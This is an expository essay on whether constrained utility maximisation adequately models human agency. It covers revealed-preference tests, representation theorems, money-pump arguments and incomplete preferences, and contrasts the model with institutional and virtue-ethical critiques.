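# Is Utility Maximisation under Constraints an Adequate Model of Agency? The Institutional and Virtue-Ethical Critiques

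## The claim and its rivals

In mainstream economics, an agent is someone who ranks outcomes and chooses the highest-ranked one that their income, time and information allow. Economists call this constrained maximisation of utility, where a utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options. They first applied the model to buyers and sellers, and later to criminals and married couples. Two groups of critics think it misdescribes how people act. Institutional economists explain what people do mainly by habits and social rules, and virtue ethicists explain it by a trained judgement about what a situation calls for.

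### A shopper's problem

Suppose Nadia has £24 a week to spend on coffee at £2 a cup and sandwiches at £4 each. If she buys c coffees and s sandwiches she spends 2c + 4s, and that sum cannot exceed 24. Let her utility be u = c × s, which means that she likes both goods and likes a mixture better than a heap of either one. These are the bundles that use up her whole budget:

| Coffees | Sandwiches | Utility (c × s) |
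|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

She buys six coffees and three sandwiches. Algebra gives the same answer as the table: if she spends everything, s = 6 − c/2, so u = 6c − c²/2, which rises until c reaches 6 and then falls. At four of each, one more coffee is worth about a whole sandwich to her but costs only half of one, so she gains by swapping half a sandwich for a coffee. At six coffees and three sandwiches, another coffee is worth about half a sandwich to her, which is also what it costs, so no further swap helps.

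With this utility function, Nadia always spends half her money on each good. If coffee goes up to £3, she should therefore drop to four coffees and keep buying three sandwiches, a prediction that a café could check.

Only the order of the numbers in the last column matters. If they were all squared, so that 18 became 324, Nadia would still buy the same lunch. Barten and Böhm, in *Consumer Theory*, state the problem without utility numbers. Their budget set contains every bundle that costs no more than the consumer's wealth, and the consumer demands a most preferred bundle in that set.

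### From pleasure to ranking

Utility used to mean something more substantial. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined it as the property by which an object tends to produce pleasure, benefit or happiness, or to prevent pain. Jevons turned this into a calculation in *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871, writing that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". He borrowed the form of the calculation from physics. Birner points out in *Metaphysical Models of Man in Economics* that Jevons used the mathematics of a lever at rest to describe the balance that two traders reach.

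The meaning of "utility" changed during this period. Ianulardo and Stella (2023), in *Theoretical and ethical reductionism and the neglect of subjectivity in economics*, follow the philosopher John Broome in dating the change to Jevons and his contemporary Edgeworth. A coat's utility had meant its usefulness for keeping someone warm and content, but it came to mean the good that the coat produces. Utility thus changed from a means to happiness into the end itself.

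Economists then dropped pleasure as well. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hicks and Allen excluded measurable utility altogether in 1934, though they still thought of preferences as real mental evaluations. Robbins (1932) took the main postulate of the theory of value to be that individuals "can arrange their preferences in an order, and in fact do so". He thought this so plain from everyday experience that it needed no controlled experiment. He also defined economics as the study of behaviour that relates ends to scarce means with alternative uses. Howson, in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, calls this still the most widely used definition of the subject.

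Samuelson complained in 1938 that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His remedy was revealed preference, a ranking inferred from what someone chose when other options were available. In a 1947 passage that Ianulardo and Stella quote, he wrote that the gradual removal of the word had left "a much less objectionable doctrine but also a less interesting one".

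*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives a current account of what remains. In its example, Jill lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Any numbers that rise with the rows are a utility function. Jill takes the banana over the apple because she prefers it. It would be a mistake to add that she prefers it because it has more utility, since the number only records the banana's place on her list.

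### Becker's extension

A ranking can cover anything, and the Chicago economist Gary Becker concluded that the economic approach applies to all human behaviour. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker (1976) defined economics by its method, which is to assume that people maximise, that markets coordinate their actions and that preferences are stable, and to hold to those assumptions "relentlessly and unflinchingly". The stable preferences are for basic things such as health, prestige and benevolence, which people get by combining market goods with their own time. Prices need not be in money. For a person whose only scarce resource is time, the price of an activity is the time it takes. On this account, people marry when they expect more utility from marriage than from staying single or searching longer, and a heavy smoker may know the risks and judge that the extra years of life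 are not worth giving up smoking for.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) said that people maximise "welfare as they conceive it". He did not mean that everyone is greedy, and he allowed that people might be altruistic, loyal, spiteful or masochistic. His list of constraints was just as wide and included imperfect memory and a limited capacity to calculate.

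### What students learn

Ianulardo and Stella looked at how four current textbooks present the model. Begg and colleagues assume that a rational consumer picks the affordable bundle with the highest utility. Lipsey and Chrystal describe each consumer as maximising utility within her resources. Mankiw and Taylor call this "the standard economic model". Their book has a short section on the neoclassical, feminist, Marxist and Austrian schools, but they do not tell students that the standard model is the neoclassical one. The CORE team present their course as a new way to teach economics, and they too devote a whole unit to constrained maximisation without naming the school it comes from. Ianulardo and Stella conclude that students learn one school's model as "the" economic approach.

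They call these books a short selection, and they chose them while arguing against the model. They say the vast majority of textbooks would look the same, but give no count. The CORE example is probably the most telling of the four, since its makers set out to do things differently. Geoffrey Hodgson, an institutional economist whose work they discuss, goes further and treats the utility-maximising agent as the defining feature of orthodox economics. He thinks reports that the mainstream has moved on are exaggerated.

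### Four claims in one sentence

"People maximise utility" can mean at least four different things, and an objection to one of them often leaves the others standing.

The claim that people maximise utility can mean that they maximise payoffs, explicit rewards, usually money, that an observer can see and count. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he confined political economy to man as a being who desires wealth, though he acknowledged how much of human nature this left out. Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interest alone moves every agent. Hay and Menzies write in *Is the model of human nature in economics fundamentally flawed?* that he knew this was not very realistic and defended it only for the subjects he was analysing, war and contract.

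A much weaker claim is that some utility function fits a person's choices. This can be true of both a miser and someone who gives away half her income, as long as each chooses consistently. Roughly, a person is consistent if she can compare any two options and her comparisons do not run in a circle, so if she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, she prefers cherries to strawberries. Economists make the claim exact with representation theorems, which prove that choices or preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some utility function, however the person arrived at them.

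On the third reading, a maximising process in the mind causes the choice. A story from Becker's Nobel lecture fits this well. Late for a student's oral examination, he worked out the chance of a parking ticket, the size of the fine and the cost of a car park, and left the car on the street. But his theory does not require such calculations. In 1976 he wrote that people need not be conscious of maximising or able to give their reasons. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* defends a middle position, on which preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause choices, while the model leaves out most of the deliberation. On that view, a person's choice may not match her preference. She may prefer one dish but order another because she wrongly believes the first is off the menu.

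Finally, the sentence can be a claim about how a rational agent ought to choose. Someone who breaks the rules of rational choice is foolish or self-defeating but not necessarily wicked, so this "ought" is not a moral one. An odd preference does not break the rules by itself. A man may prefer mouse droppings to carrots as a side dish, and he is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being ill.

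Some of these claims support others, but only in one direction. If Nadia always takes the largest sum of money on offer, then money serves as her utility function, so the claim about payoffs implies the claim about fit. The claim about fit does not imply the claim about payoffs, because a consistent donor also has a utility function. Similarly, a stable inner ranking and true beliefs would produce consistent choices, but so might a habit that involves no ranking. The claim about what is rational could be true of a population in which nobody chooses rationally.

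Writers on both sides conflate these. Bentham did so in a single sentence, claiming that pleasure and pain determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. Hay and Menzies, critics of the model, write that the thing maximised in Becker's account is "nothing other than own self-interest", although they concede in a footnote that he allowed for altruism within marriage. Becker says the opposite in the opening paragraphs of his Nobel lecture. If self-interest means whatever a person cares about, the two accounts agree, but then calling her self-interested gives no information about her motives.

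### What the model is for

How much of this has to be true depends on what the model is used for. A café owner predicting sales after a price rise needs to know how many fewer cups people will buy, and can ignore what happens in Nadia's mind. Becker often makes predictions of this kind, such as that longer waits to see a doctor reduce demand for the doctor's services, much as a higher fee would.

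Explaining a choice also requires saying where the preference behind it comes from. Otherwise every explanation would amount to "she preferred it". Economists can trace a preference between two actions to beliefs about their consequences. For example, when a company settles a lawsuit, the settlement explains why an investor's preference for its shares changes, because it alters her beliefs about the consequences of buying them.

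Economists also use utility maximisation to advise people and governments on how to choose, and in welfare economics they try to help people move up their own preference rankings. The model might be useful for this even if it describes almost nobody. But if it accurately captures a ranking that the person would reject on reflection, advice based on it might be bad.

The model is also used to design rules and machines. Becker reported that the United States Sentencing Commission used the economic analysis of crime when it wrote rules for federal judges. Anyone who designs a fine has to know how people will respond to a rule they have not met before, which is harder than extrapolating from past prices. A designer who wants a machine to maximise a stated objective does not need people to work that way too. The economist James Buchanan identified the difficulty in 1964, when he wrote that a computer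 could make every choice for a person who knew what she wanted, but that no computer could derive a utility function for a person who did not.

### The rivals, and a lost wallet

On the bus home Nadia finds a wallet with £80 in it and the owner's address, and she takes it round that evening. An economist would list her options (keep the cash, give the wallet to the driver, deliver it) and the consequences of each. Delivering it means giving up £80 and half an hour. It also spares her a bad conscience, relieves a stranger she has some sympathy for and may earn her a reward. She ranks delivery first, so she delivers the wallet. If it had held £800 or the address had been across the city, some people with her preferences would have chosen differently. Someone who maximised only payoffs, ignoring conscience and sympathy, would return the wallet only if the likely reward and any penalty avoided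 outweighed the money and the time.

An economist of the original institutionalist school, founded by Thorstein Veblen and John R. Commons, would begin with what Nadia has learnt. As a child she picked up the rule that found things go back to their owners, and the sight of a wallet with a name in it now triggers the habit. Every part of the scene, including private property, money and the address on the card, depends on institutions, meaning systems of established social rules. On this view, institutions also help to form her preferences. The new institutional economics of Douglass North and Oliver Williamson stays closer to the maximising model and treats institutions mainly as constraints on people whose preferences are given. Hay and Menzies give an example that either school could explain. In Swiss villages with a shared alpine meadow, each villager grazes only the animals that he fed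 through the winter. One can read that rule as a limit on what villagers may do, or as part of how they have come to see the meadow.

A virtue ethicist would look at what Nadia notices. She sees that the wallet also holds a hospital card with an appointment for the next morning, so she goes at once instead of leaving it at the depot. She never weighs keeping the cash as an option. Aristotle called the ability she uses phronesis, or practical wisdom. Ianulardo and Stella describe it as a capacity, developed through study and experience, to reason about particular cases and establish the right thing to do. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argues that economics has kept only prudence from the seven classical virtues and lost the rest, including justice, courage and love. Ianulardo and Stella think the loss is greater, because prudence in the old sense was itself practical wisdom, not mechanical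 maximisation.

All three accounts predict that Nadia returns the wallet by nightfall. They differ on what would have changed her mind: a larger sum, an upbringing under other rules, or a wallet without the hospital card. But an economist can reply by adding honesty, or discomfort at breaking a rule, to her utility function, so that returning the wallet again maximises her utility. Whether anything she did could then count against the model depends on what economists allow into that function.

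## What the theorems prove, and whether behaviour could refute the claim

Of those four claims, economists have proved the most about the weak one, that some utility function fits a person's choices. The conditions in their representation theorems show which choices would refute the claim. Critics and defenders disagree about whether an observer could ever detect someone making such choices.

### When a ranking has a utility function

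A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z. If the options can be listed one by one, these two conditions ensure that numbers can represent the ranking. Going down the list, one gives each option a number above those already given to options she likes less and below those already given to options she likes more, with equal numbers for ties. Such a number always exists because another fraction lies between any two fractions. John Quiggin (2011), in *The poverty of rationality*, credits the classic version of this result to the mathematician Georg Cantor and takes it to cover any consistent pattern of choice that people can observe.

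Amounts of time or petrol vary continuously, and no list contains them all. The theorem needs a further condition for these, called continuity, which requires that if she prefers x to y, she also prefers every option close enough to x over every option close enough to y. Any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles of goods has a utility function.

Without continuity, a ranking may have no utility function. Tom, who shares custody of his daughter, ranks jobs by the hours they leave him with her and uses pay only to break ties. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. Tom can compare any two jobs, and he never contradicts himself.

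Suppose he did have a utility function. For any given number of hours, a job that pays £50,000 has a higher utility than one that pays £20,000, so there is a gap between their utilities. Gaps for different hours never overlap, because any job with more hours has a higher utility than any job with fewer. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains, so there must be at least as many fractions as possible numbers of hours. But Cantor proved that a continuous scale, such as hours, has more points than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

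Continuity means that more of one good can make up for a small enough loss of another. This is a real assumption about people, because someone's preferences could violate it. Suppose Tom prefers a £50,000 job to a £20,000 job with the same hours, but would choose the £20,000 job if the better-paid one took up a single extra second of his week. Tom's preferences violate continuity.

No finite record could test it, though. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions rule nothing out when there are finitely many options. If Tom's hours come in whole minutes and every job pays less than a million pounds, then the number of minutes plus the pay in millions is a utility function for him. Tom is therefore an exception only in theory, and Quiggin is right about patterns that people can observe.

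### What independence adds

So far the numbers represent only an order of preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made them more informative by considering lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. They proved that a person's preferences between lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) sets out the axioms.

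Completeness and transitivity are as before, except that the options are now lotteries. Continuity now requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she still prefers X with a small enough chance of Z instead to Y, and still prefers Y to Z with a small enough chance of X instead. Someone who prefers £20 to £10 and £10 to death must therefore accept some tiny risk of death for an extra £10. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. If Nadia would rather go to Paris than to Rome, she would rather toss a coin between Paris and staying at home than between Rome and staying at home.

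An economist can now measure Nadia's utilities. He sets the utility of £100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, then finds the chance of £100 that she likes as much as £40 for certain. If that chance is 60 per cent, £40 has a utility of 0.6. Independence lets him replace the £40 with that 60 per cent chance wherever it appears in a larger lottery, which is why multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives the right ranking. He can predict that she will choose £40 over a coin toss for £100, because the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5, even though it pays £50 on average.

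Squaring all her utilities did not change her choice of lunch in the café, but it would reverse her choice here, because 0.6 squared is 0.36 and the coin toss still has an expected utility of 0.5. Expected utility theory is therefore stronger than the theory in the café, and easier to refute. Someone who violates independence cannot be maximising expected utility, but she may still have an ordinary utility function that ranks whole lotteries.

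### Afriat's test

A shopkeeper or an experimenter has only a finite record of prices and purchases, not anyone's whole preference ranking. In 1967 Sidney Afriat worked out which such records a utility function can fit.

If a buyer takes one bundle when another costs no more, he directly reveals a preference for the bundle he takes. He indirectly reveals a preference for x over z if a chain of direct preferences links them, such as x over y and y over z. He violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if he reveals a preference for x over y, directly or indirectly, but buys y when x costs less. Afriat proved that a record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it fits some utility function in which more is better.

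Omar buys fruit on two occasions:

| | Price of apples | Price of pears | He buys | It costs | He could have had | It would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £10 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £8 |

In week 1 he could have bought the four apples and two pears and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit. If more is better, he must strictly prefer what he bought. In week 2 he bought the four apples and two pears, although he could have bought his week 1 choice and had £2 left for more fruit.

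Afriat's theorem turns this into a search for numbers. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the week 1 and week 2 bundles, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be positive numbers that measure what an extra pound was worth to Omar in each week. A utility function fits only if

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (8 − 10) and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (8 − 10).

The first inequality requires u₂ to be smaller than u₁ and the second requires it to be larger, so no numbers satisfy both. The argument excludes every utility function in which more is better.

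Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a record fails. To calculate it, one shrinks each week's budget when working out what the buyer could have afforded. With 90 per cent of his budget, £9, Omar could still have bought the £8 bundle and had £1 left, so the contradiction remains. With 80 per cent, the rejected bundle would use up the whole £8, so his choice no longer shows that he strictly preferred what he took, and the contradiction disappears. His index is 0.8, which roughly means that one can treat him as a maximiser who wastes up to a fifth of his money.

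If he had bought six apples and two pears in week 1 and two apples and six pears in week 2, he would still have spent £10 each week. But each bundle would have cost £14 in the other week, so he would have revealed no preference between them, and his index would have been 1.

The index can also miss a violation. Suppose that in week 1 Omar buys his two apples and four pears for £10, when four apples and three pears would have cost exactly the same. In week 2 he pays £11 for the four apples and three pears, when his earlier bundle would have cost £8. He violates GARP, but even the smallest cut to his week 1 budget would put the alternative out of reach, so his index is still 1. Andrews warns of such cases and describes other indices that measure how much money a trader could extract from the buyer. If the prices in the table kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle in the week when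 it costs £8 and sell it to Omar in the week when he pays £10, making £4 on every £20 that Omar spent.

Passing the test is weak evidence of consistency. If Omar had picked a point at random on each week's budget line, he would have passed eight times in nine, because a violation requires each purchase to fall in the third of its line that he could also have afforded in the other week. Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, and under mild conditions on prices, the share of possible choices that pass approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added. In their example with two budgets, about 82 per cent pass when there are two goods and about 95 per cent when there are three. To fail, a buyer has to favour goods when they are relatively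 expensive, as Omar did with pears, and spending spread at random over hundreds of goods hardly ever does this strongly enough. A supermarket's till records are therefore a poor place to look for inconsistency. Experimenters, who now test language models as well as people, can choose budgets that make the test harder to pass by chance.

### Hodgson's argument

Omar looks like a counterexample to utility maximisation. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Hodgson (2012) denies that there could be one. He thinks the debate has confused the claim that people maximise payoffs, which experiments have refuted, with the claim that they maximise utility, which no experiment could refute.

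Hodgson cites the ultimatum game as evidence that people do not always maximise payoffs. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the division, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but in experiments people often do not play this way, and how they play varies between cultures. Similarly, some people take $10 for certain over a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average. Hodgson acknowledges that some economists still expect payoff maximisation to hold approximately when the stakes are large and people have time to learn, and that some field experiments come closer to it. Payoff maximisation has therefore failed as a universal law, but it may still be a decent approximation in some markets.

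None of this counts against utility maximisation, because the person who took the $10 may dislike risk, and the responder who rejected a low offer may value fairness. Hodgson argues that economists can accommodate inconsistent choices too. Suppose an experiment seems to show that someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A defender can say that the Z she ranked below Y differed slightly from the Z she ranked above X, perhaps only in its timing, so her preferences aren't circular. Hodgson writes this as U = f(X, E), where X now stands for what the person consumes and E for the surrounding conditions. E never stays exactly the same, so a fixed function f is compatible with any sequence of choices of X.

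His other argument is weaker. He says that because utility is unobservable, and no evidence can establish that something does not exist, nobody could show that a person is not maximising it. But Omar's utility was unobservable too, and two inequalities were enough to exclude every function of the relevant kind. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, find a similar mistake in a well-known argument by Lawrence Boland. Boland held that nobody could refute the statement that all decision-makers maximise something, because there are infinitely many things they might be maximising. Dasgupta and his colleagues reply with a statement of the same form: for everyone who grew up outside a clinic, some air pollutant they met in their first year makes people completely bald by 25. One person over 25 who grew up outside a clinic and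 has hair is enough to refute this, without testing any pollutants.

So if behaviour can't refute the claim that agents maximise utility, this is because its defenders can change the terms of the test after seeing the result, not because utility is unobservable.

### Two escapes

The easiest way to reconcile Omar's choices with utility maximisation is to redescribe his options by date, so that four apples and two pears in week 1 are a different option from four apples and two pears in week 2. He then never faced the same pair of options twice. If we assign a utility of 1 to every bundle he bought and 0 to every bundle he passed over, he maximises utility in every choice. This method works for any record of choices, and it doesn't predict what he will buy in week 3.

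Some redescriptions are better than this. Dasgupta and his colleagues imagine a man who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and the salad on hot ones. To an observer who doesn't know the weather, he seems to change his mind for no reason. Once the description includes the weather, his choices are consistent, and the observer can predict what he will eat on the next cold day. Another of their examples works the same way. A guest takes an apple from a full tray of fruit but an orange when only one apple is left, because taking the last apple would be rude.

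Their examples from game theory are more surprising, because in them a maximiser looks inconsistent. In one game, a player can choose strategy a, b or c. There is only one pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone, and in it she plays a and gets 10. Suppose c is then replaced with a new strategy, d. In the only such pair now, she plays b and gets 12. She chose a over b in the first game and b over a in the second because her opponent's best response changed, and with it the outcome that each of her strategies leads to. An observer who treated her strategies as the options would wrongly conclude that her choices were inconsistent.

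The other way to reconcile Omar's choices with utility maximisation is to suppose that he does not care at all what fruit he gets. Every bundle then has the same utility, and whatever he picks is a best choice. A constant utility function fits any record of choices. GARP excludes it only because of the assumption that more is better (non-satiation), although a weaker assumption is enough, namely that for every bundle there is another one nearby that he would strictly prefer. Without some such assumption, the £2 that Omar could have saved does not show that he failed to maximise utility.

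### What the replies concede

An experimenter can close both escapes by fixing the terms in advance. If she says beforehand that the options are bundles of fruit, whatever the date, and that more fruit is better, then Omar's choices refute the hypothesis. Dasgupta and colleagues instead rule out indifference by counting someone as a maximiser only if her choice is the single best option available. She must then satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, meaning that if she takes x when y is available, she never takes y when x is available. Given the right list of options, one violation would refute the claim.

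They then argue that this offers much less than it seems to. An observer can never know that she has the right list, because any option has infinitely many features and only the agent's own view settles which of them matter. Her experiment therefore always tests two hypotheses together: that she has described the options correctly and that the agent is consistent. If the choices look inconsistent, either hypothesis could be false. Even if they look consistent, the agent might be inconsistent under the correct description. They conclude that maximisation is neither falsifiable nor verifiable, so they agree with Hodgson's verdict but reject one of his arguments for it.

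This standard is very demanding. As the paper itself says, every experiment in any science tests several assumptions at once, so by this standard no evidence ever refutes a single hypothesis. The important question in practice is how much a defender of the theory has to invent. If Omar made both purchases within five minutes in the same quiet room, a defender who insisted that the bundles were different would have to say what had changed, and a further experiment could check it. A defender who says only that time had passed saves the theory but no longer has a reason to expect one choice from Omar rather than another.

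Another reply is that the claim is untestable but that this is not a fault. Quiggin quotes the macroeconomist Stephen Williamson as saying that if you think you have observed irrational behaviour, "you just have the wrong model." On this view, maximisation is a framework for building models, and only the models are tested against evidence. Hodgson agrees that a science can need untestable principles, such as the principle that every event has a cause. In *Altruism and morality* (2025), he also allows that utility maximisation might serve as a general framework or as a starting point for more specific explanations.

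But if a framework can fit any behaviour, the fact that it fits is no evidence for it. If Nadia buys five coffees at £3 instead of the predicted four, the café owner will discard the utility function he gave her and look for another. If she buys four, her purchase supports that particular function, not the general idea that she maximises something. Hodgson makes the same complaint about Becker, whose predictions all depend on assumptions beyond utility maximisation. Quiggin objects that economists apply the idea inconsistently. Williamson calls optimisation a key principle of modern macroeconomics, but Quiggin argues that if any regular behaviour counts as optimising, Marxist and Freudian models satisfy the principle too. He says that economists who defend optimisation this way go back to assuming far-sighted and purely selfish agents as soon as the challenge has passed.

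Quiggin calls the assumption that people maximise their self-interest "either false or vacuous". That is fair to the two versions he has in mind, but many other versions fall between them. The hypothesis that shoppers rank bundles of fruit consistently and prefer more to less is not vacuous, since Omar violated it, and it could still be true of most shoppers. A narrower form of Hodgson's point survives. The evidence can count for or against particular versions of the model that specify the options and tastes, but it cannot vindicate the bare claim that people maximise utility.

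### The money pump

Whether or not people satisfy the axioms, they might be irrational not to. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, introduces with a corrupt dean. The year is 1955, and a new professor can have one of three contracts:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

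She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title is worth a little less pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. She starts with A, and the dean lets her swap it for C if she pays him $20. She then pays him $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can avoid this by working backwards. At the last offer she would pay to swap B for A, so if she took B at the second offer, she would end up with A after paying $60, which is worse than stopping at C. So she takes C and refuses the rest. She has spent $20 on a contract she prefers to her first one, and nobody has exploited her.

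A cleverer dean asks for the money at the start. He offers to let her keep A for $20, with no more offers to follow. If she refuses, he will offer her B in place of A, and if she refuses that, C. She works backwards again. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. At the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, so she would take B. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. She pays because she looks ahead, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

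Arguments that work backwards usually rely on the questionable assumption that the agent would still trust her own good sense at points she could reach only by doing something foolish. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by using decision problems in which the choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the game. The cleverer dean's scheme is of this type, since there are no later choices to predict once the professor pays.

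The argument still has premises that one might reject. It requires that the professor's preference for A over B is worth some amount of money to her, and that she chooses by looking only at what she can still get, not at what she has already turned down. Gustafsson calls the second premise decision-tree separability.

Redescription is a problem here too. The professor might say that she prefers B to "A minus $20 when I could have kept A for free", and then she would refuse the dean's first offer. Gustafsson answers that if there were no limits on describing outcomes, every sequence of choices would count as rational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This helps an account of ideal agents, but it brings in a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the formal axioms were supposed to avoid. It doesn't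 help an observer of actual people, because those people may well care about having been cheated. Hodgson similarly says that in real life the offers come one after another, so strictly circular preferences may never be involved.

The classic pump also proves less than its users often assume. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that it applies only to circles of strict preference, and that preferences can violate transitivity without forming a circle. Someone who cannot taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes to her coffee might be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefer three to one. Other pumps aim to cover such cases. Gustafsson himself claims only that his argument for continuity is almost a money pump.

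### Gaps in a ranking

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend by these means. A person can choose between two things without ranking them, so having to choose doesn't make her preferences complete. In Thornley's example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of banknotes would make her prefer that pile. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

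Suppose she owns the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album and then to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She might accept both offers, since neither goes against her preferences, and end up a dollar down. But her preferences don't require her to accept both. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers to it. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she will not pay a dollar to get it back, so she keeps the album.

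Thornley proves that the policy never makes her act against her own preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose it did. She has turned down x and can now have y or z. The policy rules out y because she prefers x to y, so she has to take z although she prefers y to z. By transitivity, she also prefers x to z. Since she prefers x to both y and z, with foresight she would never have turned x down.

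Gustafsson has a reply. When the dealer makes his second offer, the egg is gone, and by decision-tree separability it should no longer affect her choice. A careful agent who accepts this will avoid the first trade, because it might end badly and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the egg. Gustafsson then turns her caution against her. The dealer makes four offers, each one only if she has refused the one before, and the first that she accepts ends the deal:

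1. She keeps the egg and pays $1.
2. She keeps the egg and pays $2.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the fourth offer she might go either way. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so if she is cautious she accepts it. At the second offer she then chooses between the album and the egg minus $2, and again she might go either way. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar, though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

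Thornley's policy defeats this pump as well. A woman who has refused the album will not then take the album minus a dollar, and one who has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not pay $2. She can safely refuse everything. Gustafsson and Thornley therefore disagree about one premise, whether she may consider the options she has turned down when deciding what to do next. Gustafsson thinks they are sunk costs, but Thornley thinks an agent with gaps in her preferences has good reason to keep track of them, since doing so has no downside and protects her from loss. Thornley seems right here, because the caution Gustafsson requires of her makes her lose the dollar.

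*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) also suggests that incompleteness is less damaging than it looks. It examines the reasoning behind the egg and the extra dollar and concludes that this reasoning need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not apply if completeness fails. Thornley, writing about advanced AI agents, also stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. It proves that agents who satisfy the axioms maximise expected utility, and the claim that other agents lose money needs separate, disputable premises.

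The woman with the egg would still be hard to recognise from her behaviour. If she is offered the album or the egg minus a dollar, she may take either, unless she has just given up the egg, in which case she will take only the album. An economist who recorded the two options but not her earlier choice could easily classify her as inconsistent.

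## Laboratory tests of consistent choice

Experimenters can apply GARP to generosity as well as to consumption. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave each of 176 economics students a series of budgets of tokens to divide with an anonymous partner, and varied how much a token was worth to the student and to the partner. On one budget, a student had to give up 30 cents for every 10 cents her partner received, and on another, only 10 cents for every 30.

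Forty students kept everything every time, as people who cared only about money would. Another 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whichever person would get more from them. The other 100 did not follow any of these rules exactly, but most were still consistent. Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and 14 of those would have passed after a tiny change to their choices. Three students scored below 0.95 on Afriat's efficiency index, a threshold that economists often use but that the theory does not specify. More than three-quarters of the students therefore did not always maximise their own payoffs, but some utility function fits the choices of almost all of them at least approximately.

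In the last session, Andreoni and Miller added a test for spite. A student who held 10 points while her partner held 130 could set the value of every point from zero to ten cents. By their count, 23 per cent of students were sometimes willing to lose money to leave the partner with less. A utility function could fit these students too, but not one in which more money for either person is always better.

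### Scores in the wider population

Economics students with calculators are a favourable sample for a test of consistent choice. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that the computer drew at random. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so.

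Participants' efficiency scores averaged 0.881 but varied widely. Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, reported a median of 0.930 and a tenth percentile of 0.676, so about one participant in ten chose as if willing to waste at least 32 per cent of the money. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among households with similar incomes and education.

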